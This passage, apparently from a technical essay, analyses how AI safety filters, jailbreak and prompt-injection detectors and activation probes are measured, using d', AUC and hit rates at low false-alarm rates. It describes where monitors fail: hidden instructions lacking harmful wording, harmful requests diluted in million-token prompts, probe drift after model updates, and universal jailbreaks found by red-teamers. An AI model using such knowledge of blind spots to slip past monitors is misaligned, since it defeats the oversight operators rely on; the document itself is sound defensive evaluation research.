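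Each column of the table shows the effect of the benchmark alone. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same filter at the same threshold has a d' of 3.65, 3.06 or 2.31, depending on how many subtle items the tester included. A rival filter that detects every harmful item equally well, with a d' of 2.5, would catch 57% of harmful items at the same false-alarm rate. The first filter beats it if 20% of the harmful items are subtle, catching 77%, but loses if 50% are, catching 49%. Both results are correct for their own test sets. An operator worried about careful attackers would prefer the rival in either case, because it catches 57% of the subtle items and the first filter catches 3%.

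Real harmful items can cluster in this way. In the tests of *Reflex-Guard*, scores for three families of attack prompts clustered tightly around means of 0.79, 0.63 and 0.05. At the default threshold of 0.25, the filter caught every prompt in the first two families and none in the third. The third family supplied 60 of the 220 prompts, so the pooled hit rate was 73%. With twice as many prompts from that family, it would have been 57%. Both figures reflect the mix of prompts in the test more than the filter's performance, and neither accounts for attacks that appear after testing.

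The choice of items also has a large effect on d'. In the previous table of nine benchmarks, the same filter at its default threshold has a d' of 0.78 on SafeRLHF and 2.86 on XSTest. The whole range can't be attributed to item difficulty, because the benchmarks also differ in their definitions of harm and the quality of their labels. Even so, a combined d' for the nine would depend on how many items each one contributed.

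### Safe items of unequal difficulty

The choice of safe items affects d' just as strongly, because d' gives equal weight to z(H) and z(F). *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the forerunner of the Anthropic system mentioned earlier, a pair of filters, one for prompts and one for responses, trained to block information about chemical weapons. The false-alarm rate on harmless chemistry questions was 1.50% for those from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 26.05% for those from GPQA, a set of much harder science questions.

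In z units these rates are −2.17 and −0.64, so swapping one set of safe questions for the other changes d' by 1.53, whatever the hit rate. If the filters caught 90% of harmful items, d' would be 3.45 with the MMLU questions and 1.92 with the GPQA questions. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the nine models in Hu's comparison, excluding the outlier Llama-3.1-8B.

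Sharma and colleagues suggest that judging complex technical content may take more expertise than the filters have. In support of this, they found that larger filters generally raised fewer false alarms on both sets of questions at the same level of robustness to attacks. The high false-alarm rate on GPQA is therefore a real weakness, and a developer who left such questions out of a benchmark would hide it.

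Ordinary traffic contains few such questions. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Anthropic's chatbot service. They blocked 3.4% of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, beyond those the model itself refused. A small group of difficult items can still cause most of the false alarms. If one conversation in a hundred were as hard for the filters as a GPQA chemistry question, that group alone would add 0.26 percentage points, about two-thirds of the 0.38-point increase.

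Sharma and colleagues set a separate false-alarm limit for each kind of safe content instead of pooling them, then picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. They allowed false alarms to increase by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. For single-turn WildChat prompts, they capped the total false-alarm rate at 5%.

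## Comparing filters at very low false-alarm rates

The tightest limit that Sharma and colleagues set on extra false alarms was half a percentage point. That would still be loose for a large service, because it allows 50,000 wrong flags in ten million harmless exchanges. The classifiers that Kramár and colleagues compared raised false alarms on 0.1% to 1.9% of ordinary short coding prompts, or 10,000 to 190,000 wrong flags in ten million. Because real attacks are very rare, Kramár and colleagues weighted this false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate when they chose thresholds. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, one missed attack still counts as much as 10,000 false alarms under this weighting.

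### The share of flags that are correct

With a base rate π, the share of flags that are correct, known as precision, is

πH / [πH + (1 − π)F].

Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful and a filter has H = 90% and F = 0.05%. Ten million exchanges contain 100 harmful ones, of which the filter flags 90. It also flags about 5,000 safe ones, so only 1.8% of its flags are correct. Catching every harmful exchange would raise this share to 2.0%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 3.5%.

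The filter's d' is 4.57, far above most values in the earlier comparisons, but d' alone is not enough to calculate the 1.8%. The table shows results for the same filter and the same ten million exchanges at other thresholds, under the equal-variance model.

| F | H | False flags | True flags | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 10,000 | 93 | 0.9% |
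| 0.05% | 90% | 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 80% | 1,000 | 80 | 7% |
| 0.001% | 62% | 100 | 62 | 38% |

d' is 4.57 in every row of the table. The base rate matters as much as the false-alarm rate: if one exchange in 1,000 were harmful, 64% of the flags at F = 0.05% would be correct. How much a low share of correct flags matters depends on what follows a flag. At the same F and the table's base rate, a system that refuses every flagged exchange wrongly refuses 5,000 in ten million. If a person reviews each flag instead, that person reads about 56 harmless exchanges for every harmful one.

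Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the effect for detectors of AI agents acting on an attacker's planted instructions. One detector had an AUC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, which implies that it flagged hijacked sessions only about four times as often as harmless ones. Changing the proportion of difficult harmless sessions moved its precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. In the 11 published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test items in sets containing both classes. Precision measured on such a set is a poor guide to precision in a service where attacks are rare.

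### Thresholds and flag rates in production

The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* work at about the false-alarm rate in this example. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat exchanges. They then ran their final system on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording its verdicts without acting on them (a shadow deployment). The system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported for the earlier system.

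Most of the drop from 0.38% must come from differences other than the new design, such as thresholds, training or the traffic itself. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design, with thresholds set at 0.1% on WildChat, refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final system. The 0.38% figure is also imprecise, because it represents only 19 of 5,000 conversations.

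If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, hits add at most 0.001 percentage points to the flag rate, so the flag rate is a good estimate of the false-alarm rate F, but it contains no information about the hit rate H. Any filter can reach a flag rate of 0.05% with a high enough threshold, so only evidence about attacks, such as red-teaming results, can show whether detection improved.

In the final system, the first-stage probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. That is roughly a hundred times the final flag rate, so developers should compare first-stage probes near F = 5% and whole systems near F = 0.05%.

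### The argument against whole-curve summaries

Critics of AUC and d' argue that deployed filters operate at one end of the ROC curve, while these indices summarise the whole curve or extrapolate from another part of it. Tehabsim and colleagues found an example among their jailbreak detectors. On Llama 3, a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's internal representation with reference prompts at successive layers, had a mean AUC of 0.962 over the 12 attack families, compared with 0.938 for a linear probe. MTK also had the higher mean hit rate with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, 74% to 68%. With thresholds set for 1%, the probe caught 42%, the best result of any internal detector, and MTK caught only 17%.

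Privacy researchers had the same dispute several years earlier, over membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Most papers judged these attacks by accuracy or AUC until *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that an attacker needs a few confident identifications rather than slightly better guesses about everyone. The paper describes two imaginary attacks with the same accuracy. The first identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, while the second is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Only the first violates anyone's privacy.

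Real attacks behaved similarly. The table gives results for three attacks on models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. One attack scores examples by the model's prediction error alone. Another makes confident guesses only about unusual examples. The third, Carlini and colleagues' LiRA, compares how likely the model's output would be with and without the example in training. The d' and prediction columns are calculated from the published accuracies, assuming each is the best the attack can reach at any threshold.

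| Attack | Balanced accuracy | d' implied | H at F = 0.1%, equal variance | H at F = 0.1%, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error alone | 59.4% | 0.48 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Unusual examples only | 53.5% | 0.18 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 0.71 | 0.9% | 8.4% |

Accuracy ranks the first two attacks in the wrong order for anyone who needs few false alarms, and converting it to d' does not correct the order. For LiRA, the equal-variance prediction is too low by a factor of almost ten. LiRA's one-point d' rises from 1.71 at F = 0.1% to 2.25 at F = 0.001%, where the attack identifies 2.2% of members.

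Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the hit rate at a fixed low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes so that the low end is visible.

### Three measures of the low end

The hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate directly measures what the operator wants to know, without depending on the base rate or on assumptions about the score distributions. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, chose it over the F1 score because it doesn't depend on the base rate, and misuse is far more common in a benchmark than in real traffic. But they fixed the false-alarm limit at 10%, which would allow a million false flags in ten million exchanges. Two papers that report the hit rate at a "low" false-alarm rate can be describing quite different parts of the ROC curve.

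The measure can also be unstable. For one family of attack prompts on Llama 2, Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK's hit rate jumped from 11% to 100% as its false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The prompts in that family have similar scores, so a small change in the threshold can make the difference between catching almost none of them and catching all of them.

Judging a filter by its intended false-alarm rate instead of its actual one can also mislead. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor for AI agents had an AUC of 0.943 on 762 unseen requests, and caught 71% of the harmful ones at a threshold meant to keep false alarms within 5%. Equal variance predicts 72% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the monitor seems to do about as well as its AUC implies. However, the actual false-alarm rate was 2.1%, where equal variance predicts only 57%. Testers should therefore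 publish the actual false-alarm rate as well as the intended one.

Partial AUC, the area under the ROC curve from F = 0 to a chosen limit, reduces the dependence on a single threshold. Dividing it by the limit gives the average hit rate over that range. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on membership inference, reports partial AUC beside the hit rate at fixed low false-alarm rates and argues that partial AUC is more stable. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) objects that the tester must choose the limit in advance and that the choice is subjective. Partial AUC also gives little weight to the lowest false-alarm rates. With a limit of 10%, rates between 1% and 10% get 90% of the weight in the average, and those below 0.1% get 1%.

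A logarithmic axis corrects this weighting by giving the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues plotted the hit rate against the logarithm of F, from F = 0.001 to F = 0.1, and took the area under that curve, which they call log-space AUROC. They considered the ordinary AUC unreliable at low false-alarm rates and the hit rate at a single false-alarm rate too noisy. Drug researchers use the same range to rank candidate molecules, because they can test only the few with the highest scores. The formula in *Advancements in Ligand-Based Virtual Screening* divides the area by the width of the range on the logarithmic axis, so that a perfect classifier scores 1 and a random one about 0.0215.

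The three invented filters from the discussion of unequal variance show how much the choice matters. Filter A's harmful and harmless scores have equal variances, B's harmful scores are widely spread, and C's harmful scores are tightly bunched.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.983 | 0.968 | 0.975 |
| Partial AUC to F = 10%, as an average hit rate | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Log-space AUROC, F from 0.1% to 10% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
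| Hit rate at F = 0.1% | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.04 |

The AUC ranks B last, but the other three measures rank it first. Partial AUC barely separates A from B because their curves cross inside its range. Log-space AUROC separates them clearly, but it gives C a score of 0.45 even though C catches only 4% of harmful items at F = 0.1%. An average can obscure poor performance at very low false-alarm rates, so it should be reported alongside the hit rate at the deployed false-alarm rate, not in place of it.

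Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used log-space AUROC to test whether probes that need little compute could replace separate guard models for detecting requests about biological weapons. A probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which added about 0.6% to the compute needed to run the guarded model. Two other probes did better than a classifier that added 2% but worse than one that added 9%. One took the highest value of a running average of token scores, and the other used the activations after a question appended to the prompt. Retraining only the guarded model's last layer produced a detector that performed about as well as a classifier that added 25%. The test included about 6,500 harmful prompts, none of them written to defeat these particular detectors.

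The range they chose goes down only to 0.1%, twice the production flag rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and half of its weight falls above 1%. Their harmless test prompts partly make up for this because they include OR-Bench prompts, which look harmful. A threshold that flags 0.1% of the test set would therefore probably flag less of ordinary traffic.

### How many safe items the tail needs

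A test with 10,000 safe items gives about ten false alarms at F = 0.1%. The 95% interval for the true rate, given ten false alarms, runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Filter A's hit rate is 38% at the lower rate and 54% at the upper, so uncertainty about F alone leaves a 16-point range in the hit rate.

The standard error of a small false-alarm rate, as a proportion of the rate, is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of false alarms. Reducing it to 10% requires 100 false alarms, which means testing about 100,000 safe items if F is 0.1%, or 200,000 if F is 0.05%. To show only that F is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence, a tester needs 3,000 safe items with no false alarms. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between filters with false-alarm rates of 0.073% and 0.050%, a tester needs about 180,000 safe items for each filter. These figures assume that the items are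 independent, so a test needs more if many of them come from the same users.

Public evaluations are often much smaller. Tehabsim and colleagues measured false alarms on 500 safe prompts, so a 1% rate means five prompts. On Llama 3 at that level, MTK raised three false alarms and the probe raised two. The thresholds came from a separate set of about 1,000 prompts, and only about ten of those scored above each threshold. The probe's 25-point lead is large, but its exact size is uncertain.

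A company with a popular AI system can estimate a very low false-alarm rate by counting flags in its own traffic. Harmful items are much harder to collect, because ten million exchanges contain only 100 at the base rate assumed here. The hit rate therefore usually comes from attacks that testers wrote or collected, and a d' that combines it with a production false-alarm rate depends on which attacks they chose.

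### When a model gives the better estimate

The index d' is most useful when the test is small. Suppose a tester has 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful items and wants to know filter A's hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A direct measurement would be too unreliable, because the tester can expect only one false alarm. The tester can instead measure d' at a false-alarm rate of 10%, where there are about 100 false alarms, and use the equal-variance model to predict the hit rate at 0.1%. That prediction has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for a direct measurement with ten times as many safe items.

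This advantage depends entirely on the model being correct. For filter B, as shown earlier, the same procedure predicts less than half the true hit rate. Collecting more items at F = 10% would make that prediction more precise without correcting the error.

Parodi, Verda and colleagues (2022), in *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, compared tests of whole and partial AUCs on medical data. For two genes used as markers of ovarian cancer, measured in 53 tissue samples, both ROC curves were consistent with the symmetrical shape that equal variance produces. The whole AUCs differed significantly (p = 0.027), but the partial AUCs up to F = 20% did not (p = 0.141). For two markers of mesothelioma, one curve was clearly asymmetrical, and the partial AUCs gave stronger evidence of a difference (p < 0.001) than the whole AUCs (p = 0.043). Parodi and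 colleagues recommend testing the shape first and comparing whole AUCs only if the symmetrical model is not rejected.

Passing such a test does not justify extrapolating to F = 0.1%. With 53 samples, the test can detect only large departures from the assumed shape, and even a good fit over most of the curve leaves the tail uncertain. The formulas in that paper describe a curve with a constant odds ratio, meaning that the odds of a flag on a harmful item are a fixed multiple of the odds on a safe one. Parodi and colleagues treat it as the equal-variance normal curve, and the two are nearly the same in the middle. With a multiple of 201, the constant-odds-ratio curve matches filter A at F = 10% and stays within three points of A's hit rate from F = 2% to F = 50%. At F = 0.1%, its hit rate is 17%, while A's is 46%.

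LiRA uses normal distributions more safely. For each example, Carlini and colleagues convert the models' confidence to logits, which are approximately normal, and fit one normal curve for models trained on the example and another for models trained without it. They match an earlier method that assumes no distribution, and they train 400 times fewer models to do so. But they judge the attack by counting hits and false alarms, down to F = 0.001%. A filter developer could likewise use d' on a small test to discard weak candidates, then count false alarms on ordinary traffic before choosing among the strongest.

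## New attack styles, new traffic and model updates

The index d' measures the distance between a filter's scores for two particular populations, one safe and one harmful, so it depends on those populations as well as on the filter. Both populations change over time. A filter whose weights never change can become worse at detecting attacks when attackers adopt a new style, or raise more false alarms when users start sending different requests. A probe's scores also change when a company updates the model it guards, even for identical prompts, because the probe reads that model's activations.

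### Four ways for scores to move

Suppose a filter's scores have a mean of 0 for safe content and 3 for harmful content, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The operator sets the threshold at 2.33, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1% and a hit rate of 75%. The table shows the effects of several changes if the threshold stays at 2.33.

| Change | d' | F | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 1.0% | 75% |
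| Harmful scores fall by 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.0% | 57% |
| Safe scores rise by 0.5 | 2.50 | 3.4% | 75% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 3.00 | 3.4% | 88% |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.2% | 57% |
| All scores stretch by a quarter | 3.00 | 3.1% | 87% |
| All scores shrink by a fifth | 3.00 | 0.2% | 54% |

When all scores rise by half a standard deviation, the means are still 3 standard deviations apart, so d' stays the same. But the threshold is then only 1.83 standard deviations above the safe mean, and the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 3.4%. The proportional increase is larger for filters with lower false-alarm rates. The same shift would multiply a rate of 5% by 2.5 and a rate of 0.1% by almost 5.

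A stretch multiplies every score's distance from a fixed point, here the safe mean, by the same factor. The spreads and the gap between the means both grow by that factor, so d' stays the same. The effect on the two rates depends on which point is fixed, and neither rate would change if it were the threshold. If the spreads grew to 1.25 but the means stayed at 0 and 3, d' would fall to 2.4.

The hit rate drops to 57% whether all scores fall or only the scores for harmful content do, but the remedies differ. If all scores fell, lowering the threshold by 0.5 restores the original rates. If only the scores for harmful content fell, the same adjustment restores the 75% hit rate but raises the false-alarm rate to 3.4%, and only a better filter can restore both original rates.

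In live traffic, the flag rate rises immediately when scores for safe content rise, but it barely changes when scores for harmful content fall. If all scores fall, the flag rate drops, and users may welcome the change.

### Model updates under a frozen probe

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens when a language model is updated but the probe and its threshold stay the same. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and chose thresholds that flagged 1% of a set of safe prompts. Then they replaced the model with a later version and scored the same test prompts again. They tested 16 updates to open-weight models of up to nine billion parameters and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests.

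The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise came when the instruction-tuned release of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. The d' and c values in the table below are calculated from the published rates, and the last row shows the updated model after Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored safe prompts.

| Mistral-7B probe | F | H | AUC | d' | c |
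|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.01% | 39.6% | 0.917 | 2.06 | 1.29 |
| After, old threshold | 15.12% | 79.1% | 0.911 | 1.84 | 0.11 |
| After, new threshold | about 1% | 35.1% | 0.911 | 1.94 | 1.35 |

The update multiplied false alarms by 15 and doubled the hit rate, so a tester who ran only the attacks would have thought the filter had improved. Almost all of the change was in the criterion. The AUC fell by 0.0058, and no AUC in the 18 tests changed by more. The last row separates the two causes of the drop in d'. At the same false-alarm rate of 1%, d' is 0.12 lower than before, a small but real loss of detection. The other 0.10 arises because the updated probe's zROC slope is slightly below 1, and it appears only at the old threshold, which is now more lenient.

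The one large change in the other direction is more worrying for safety. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the hit rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5% and the false-alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value. One-point d' barely changed, from about 3.0 to 2.9. An operator who checked only d' and user complaints would not have noticed that the filter now missed nearly two-thirds of harmful prompts.

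It is less clear how often updates cause such damage. Shire and Kim found it in eight of nine tests in one group, where most updates turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one. They found it in three of nine tests in another group, where most updates replaced one instruction-tuned model with another. The groups also differed in their data and in how the models received the prompts, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the kind of update.

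### Why the rates moved, and which checks notice

Shire and Kim explain the changes with a two-moment model, which uses only the mean and standard deviation of the safe scores. Let these be μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. The model moves each old score x to

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the moved scores reach the threshold. In other words, it assumes that the update shifted and stretched the safe scores but left the shape of their distribution alone.

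For the second group of updates, Shire and Kim registered their predictions before they had any evaluation scores. The model, which shifts and stretches the scores, came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in the false-alarm rate in 90.5% of 63 cases (nine updates, with probes at seven layers each). Shifting the scores without stretching them did so in 73.0%. Many of these rates had barely moved and were therefore easy to match. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model matched 77% and the shift alone 41%, so stretching is a substantial part of an update's effect. The model can only explain a change after the fact, because it needs the new scores of the same prompts whose false-alarm rate it reproduces.

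An operator can apply this idea after an update, without any new labels, by running the estimated-rate check. The operator calculates the mean and standard deviation of the stored safe prompts' new scores and, treating the scores as normal, estimates the share above the old threshold. The check flags the update if this estimate is at least double, or at most half, the same estimate for the old model. Suppose an update raises the safe mean from 0 to 0.3 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. At a threshold of 2.33, the estimated false-alarm rate then rises from 1% to 4.6%. The change in mean alone would have raised it to 2.1%, and the change in standard deviation alone to 2.6%.

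Shire and Kim compared this check with others on the first group of updates, using probes at many layers, which gave 156 cases. They counted a case as damaged if its false-alarm rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half. The AUC check comes from an earlier benchmark by Duan and raises an alarm if the AUC has dropped by at least 0.05 or is now below 0.70.

| Check | Damaged cases detected | Undamaged cases cleared |
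|---|---|---|
| AUC check | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored safe prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUC check misses nearly everything because the damage comes from where the scores fall relative to the threshold, which the AUC doesn't measure. A check based on area d' would do no better. Counting flags among the stored prompts works about as well as the estimate. Counting still gives some wrong results, partly because only about ten of 1,000 prompts score above a threshold set to flag 1% of them.

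A check on stored prompts also covers only the population they came from. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the probe's false-alarm rate rose by a factor of 1.2 on ordinary safe prompts, but by a factor of 2.2 on the safe prompts in XSTest that sound dangerous. An operator whose users often send prompts like these would need to store some of them as well.

A separate guard model that reads only text does not have this weakness, since it gives the same text the same score whichever model it protects. Updating the protected model may still change the traffic the guard scores, because the new model writes different responses.

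### New attacks on prompt-injection detectors

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, kept three released detectors fixed (ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2) and changed the prompts instead. The detectors look for prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker places in text an AI system will read, such as an email, to divert the system from its task. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the safe prompts in a benchmark of direct injections, then kept that threshold for every other test.

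Biswas reports results for five "shifts", but one is the benchmark used to set the threshold and another contains only safe prompts. The other three contain jailbreaks, harmful content hidden in documents, and hidden instructions that redirect the system without harmful wording. Miss rates ranged from 0.01, for the larger Prompt-Guard model on jailbreaks, to 0.97, for the smaller one on hidden instructions.

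The table compares the original benchmark with the hidden instructions. Biswas added the fourth detector, a general-purpose language model (Qwen2.5-7B) whose score is the probability it gives to the answer "yes". The d' values are calculated from the published rates.

| Detector | Test set | Miss rate | F | AUC | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | Direct | 0.55 | 1.0% | 0.88 | 2.21 |
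| ProtectAI-v2 | Hidden instructions | 0.69 | 39.7% | 0.42 | −0.24 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | Direct | 0.53 | 1.0% | 0.94 | 2.25 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | Hidden instructions | 0.69 | 14.5% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | Direct | 0.84 | 1.0% | 0.78 | 1.34 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | Hidden instructions | 0.97 | 2.7% | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-7B | Direct | 0.31 | 1.0% | 0.96 | 2.82 |
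| Prompted Qwen2.5-7B | Hidden instructions | 0.81 | 0.1% | 0.91 | 2.23 |

The three dedicated detectors lost most or all of their ability to distinguish attacks from safe items, and changing the threshold cannot restore it. ProtectAI-v2 flagged harmless documents more often than documents with hidden instructions. The attacks were new, and the safe items had also changed, from short prompts to emails and tables. In further experiments, Biswas found that the detectors respond mainly to harmful wording, which the hidden instructions lack. About two in five of the document attacks worked on two small language models. The attacks that the two larger detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught.

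The prompted model missed 81% of the hidden instructions, but its false-alarm rate also fell tenfold, so much of the loss came from lower scores on safe and malicious documents alike. The AUC also dropped, from 0.96 to 0.91, so Biswas goes too far in calling this purely a failure of the threshold. Under the equal-variance model, lowering the threshold until false alarms returned to 1% would raise the hit rate from 19% to between 33% (estimated from the AUC) and 46% (estimated from one-point d'). The higher estimate depends on a false-alarm rate based on about one false alarm among 778 safe documents.

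New attacks do not always lower d'. On jailbreaks, d' was 3.3 for both ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard model, well above their values on the original benchmark. ProtectAI-v2 missed only 14% of the jailbreaks, probably because they resemble the attacks such detectors are trained on.

Biswas's main finding is that, on every test set with enough misses to measure, the detectors' average score on missed attacks corresponded to a probability of at least 0.99 that the text was safe. This is mostly because the thresholds were very low, between 0.004 and 0.028. Any missed attack must score below the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.004 its implied probability of being safe is above 0.996. Even attacks that were caught could have low scores. The larger Prompt-Guard model caught 78% of the harmful content hidden in documents, but its average score on all of that content, caught or missed,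 was only about 0.09. Even so, a system that uses such a score as the probability of an attack will treat unsafe text as safe.

### Prompts of a million tokens

Changes in prompt length can have as much effect as changes in attack style. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and set the thresholds without using any long ones. They tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, made by adding whole code repositories to short requests. The table shows the error rates of five probes at their fixed thresholds, with d' calculated separately for short and long prompts. The safe items are ordinary coding requests in both cases.

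| How the probe combines its token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short safe prompts flagged | Long safe prompts flagged | d', short | d', long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 3.40 | 0.20 |
| Highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% | 3.53 | 3.21 |
| Learned weights (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 4.03 | undefined |
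| Sum of 20 maxima | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% | 3.59 | undefined |
| Highest weighted average in a short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.82 | 4.12 |

The five probes have similar d' values on short prompts. The attention probe has the highest, but it misses 88% of the long attacks, and the probe that adds up 20 maxima flags 82% of long harmless prompts. Comparing the probes only on short prompts would not have revealed either failure.

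The failures follow from how the probes combine token scores. In a plain average, a harmful request of 100 tokens within 900,000 tokens of code has a weight of only one in 9,000, which lowers the prompt's score. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but a longer prompt gives harmless text more chances to produce one high score. If each token independently had a one in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger a flag about 1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would almost always trigger one. The scores of neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the effect on real prompts is weaker.

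Kramár and colleagues selected the probe in the last row for further experiments. It averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which limits both problems. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, with 1.3% of long attacks missed and 1.2% of long safe prompts flagged, but training cost 22 times as much. General-purpose language models can also miss more attacks when the prompts are long. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% and 6%.

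### When attackers respond to the filter

All of these tests use a fixed collection of attacks, but real attackers can try a prompt, see whether the filter blocks it and change their approach. The hit rate is an average over the attacks that testers included, while an attacker needs only one that works and can then reuse it. If a filter catches every attack in 99 families and none in the hundredth, its average hit rate is 99%, but anyone who finds the hundredth family gets through every time. One-point d' has the same weakness because it is calculated from the hit rate.

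The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of prompts built with publicly known jailbreaks and 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to disguise their purpose. At the probe's false-alarm rate on ordinary short prompts, these miss rates correspond to d' values of 4.4 and 2.7. The language model did not adapt its rewrites to the filter's responses. The researchers had tried a method that used feedback from failed attempts and found it no better than a single rewrite.

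Cunningham and colleagues measured robustness by how hard it was to find a working attack. They offered participants up to $35,000 for extracting detailed answers to eight dangerous questions from a protected model. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The vulnerability discovery rate is the number of such attacks divided by the number of queries participants submitted.

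Participants found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries (0.0187 per thousand) against the earlier design, which judges prompts and responses separately. They found 2 in 226,000 (0.0089 per thousand) against a classifier that reads each response together with the conversation before it. Both systems had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat exchanges, so the lower rate did not come from a stricter setting on that traffic.

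The counts are too small to establish a twofold difference. If the two systems were equally robust and the 15 vulnerabilities fell at random among the queries, the newer one would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. Later designs had similar or lower rates, with 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries and 1 in 198,000. Together, the three newer designs had 8 in 993,000, and chance would produce a gap this large in their favour about 4% of the time. However, the organisers had changed the rewards and half of the questions by then.

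A d' calculated from stored attacks measures how well a filter detects attacks people have already invented. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested let through about 1.4% at a WildChat refusal rate of 0.1%. If 1.4% is the miss rate, d' is about 5.3. That is high, but it does not measure how long people would need to invent another attack. Calculating a hit rate from the red-teamers' own queries would not help, because most of those queries are failed attempts, and less skilled participants would make the filter look better.

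The discovery rate depends on who is looking and what they earn, so it is not a worst case either. No participant in the reward programme found an attack that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in nearly full detail, but experts outside the programme found universal attacks on it using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues also discovered that faults in the surrounding software could let attacks through. A d' based on correctly computed scores would not reveal such faults.

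### What separate d' values for each attack family add

Even so, a fixed test can show where a filter is already weak if the tester calculates d' separately for each attack family. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guard models on 79,331 prompts from four datasets. Qwen Guard had the highest overall hit rate, 84%, but it caught 98% of violent prompts and only 73% of threats. All the safe prompts came from one dataset, so every category has the same false-alarm rate. The difference in d' between two categories is therefore the difference in z(H), which is 1.45 for violence and threats.

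Qwen Guard led overall but was not the best choice for every family. On 154 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT dataset, it caught 55% and WildGuard caught all of them, even though WildGuard's overall hit rate was ten points lower. WildGuard also flagged fewer safe prompts (41%, against 46%). Both false-alarm rates are high partly because an automatic toxicity score decided which prompts counted as safe, and many were borderline. The absolute d' values are therefore a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic, but the gaps between families still indicate where each filter needs more training.

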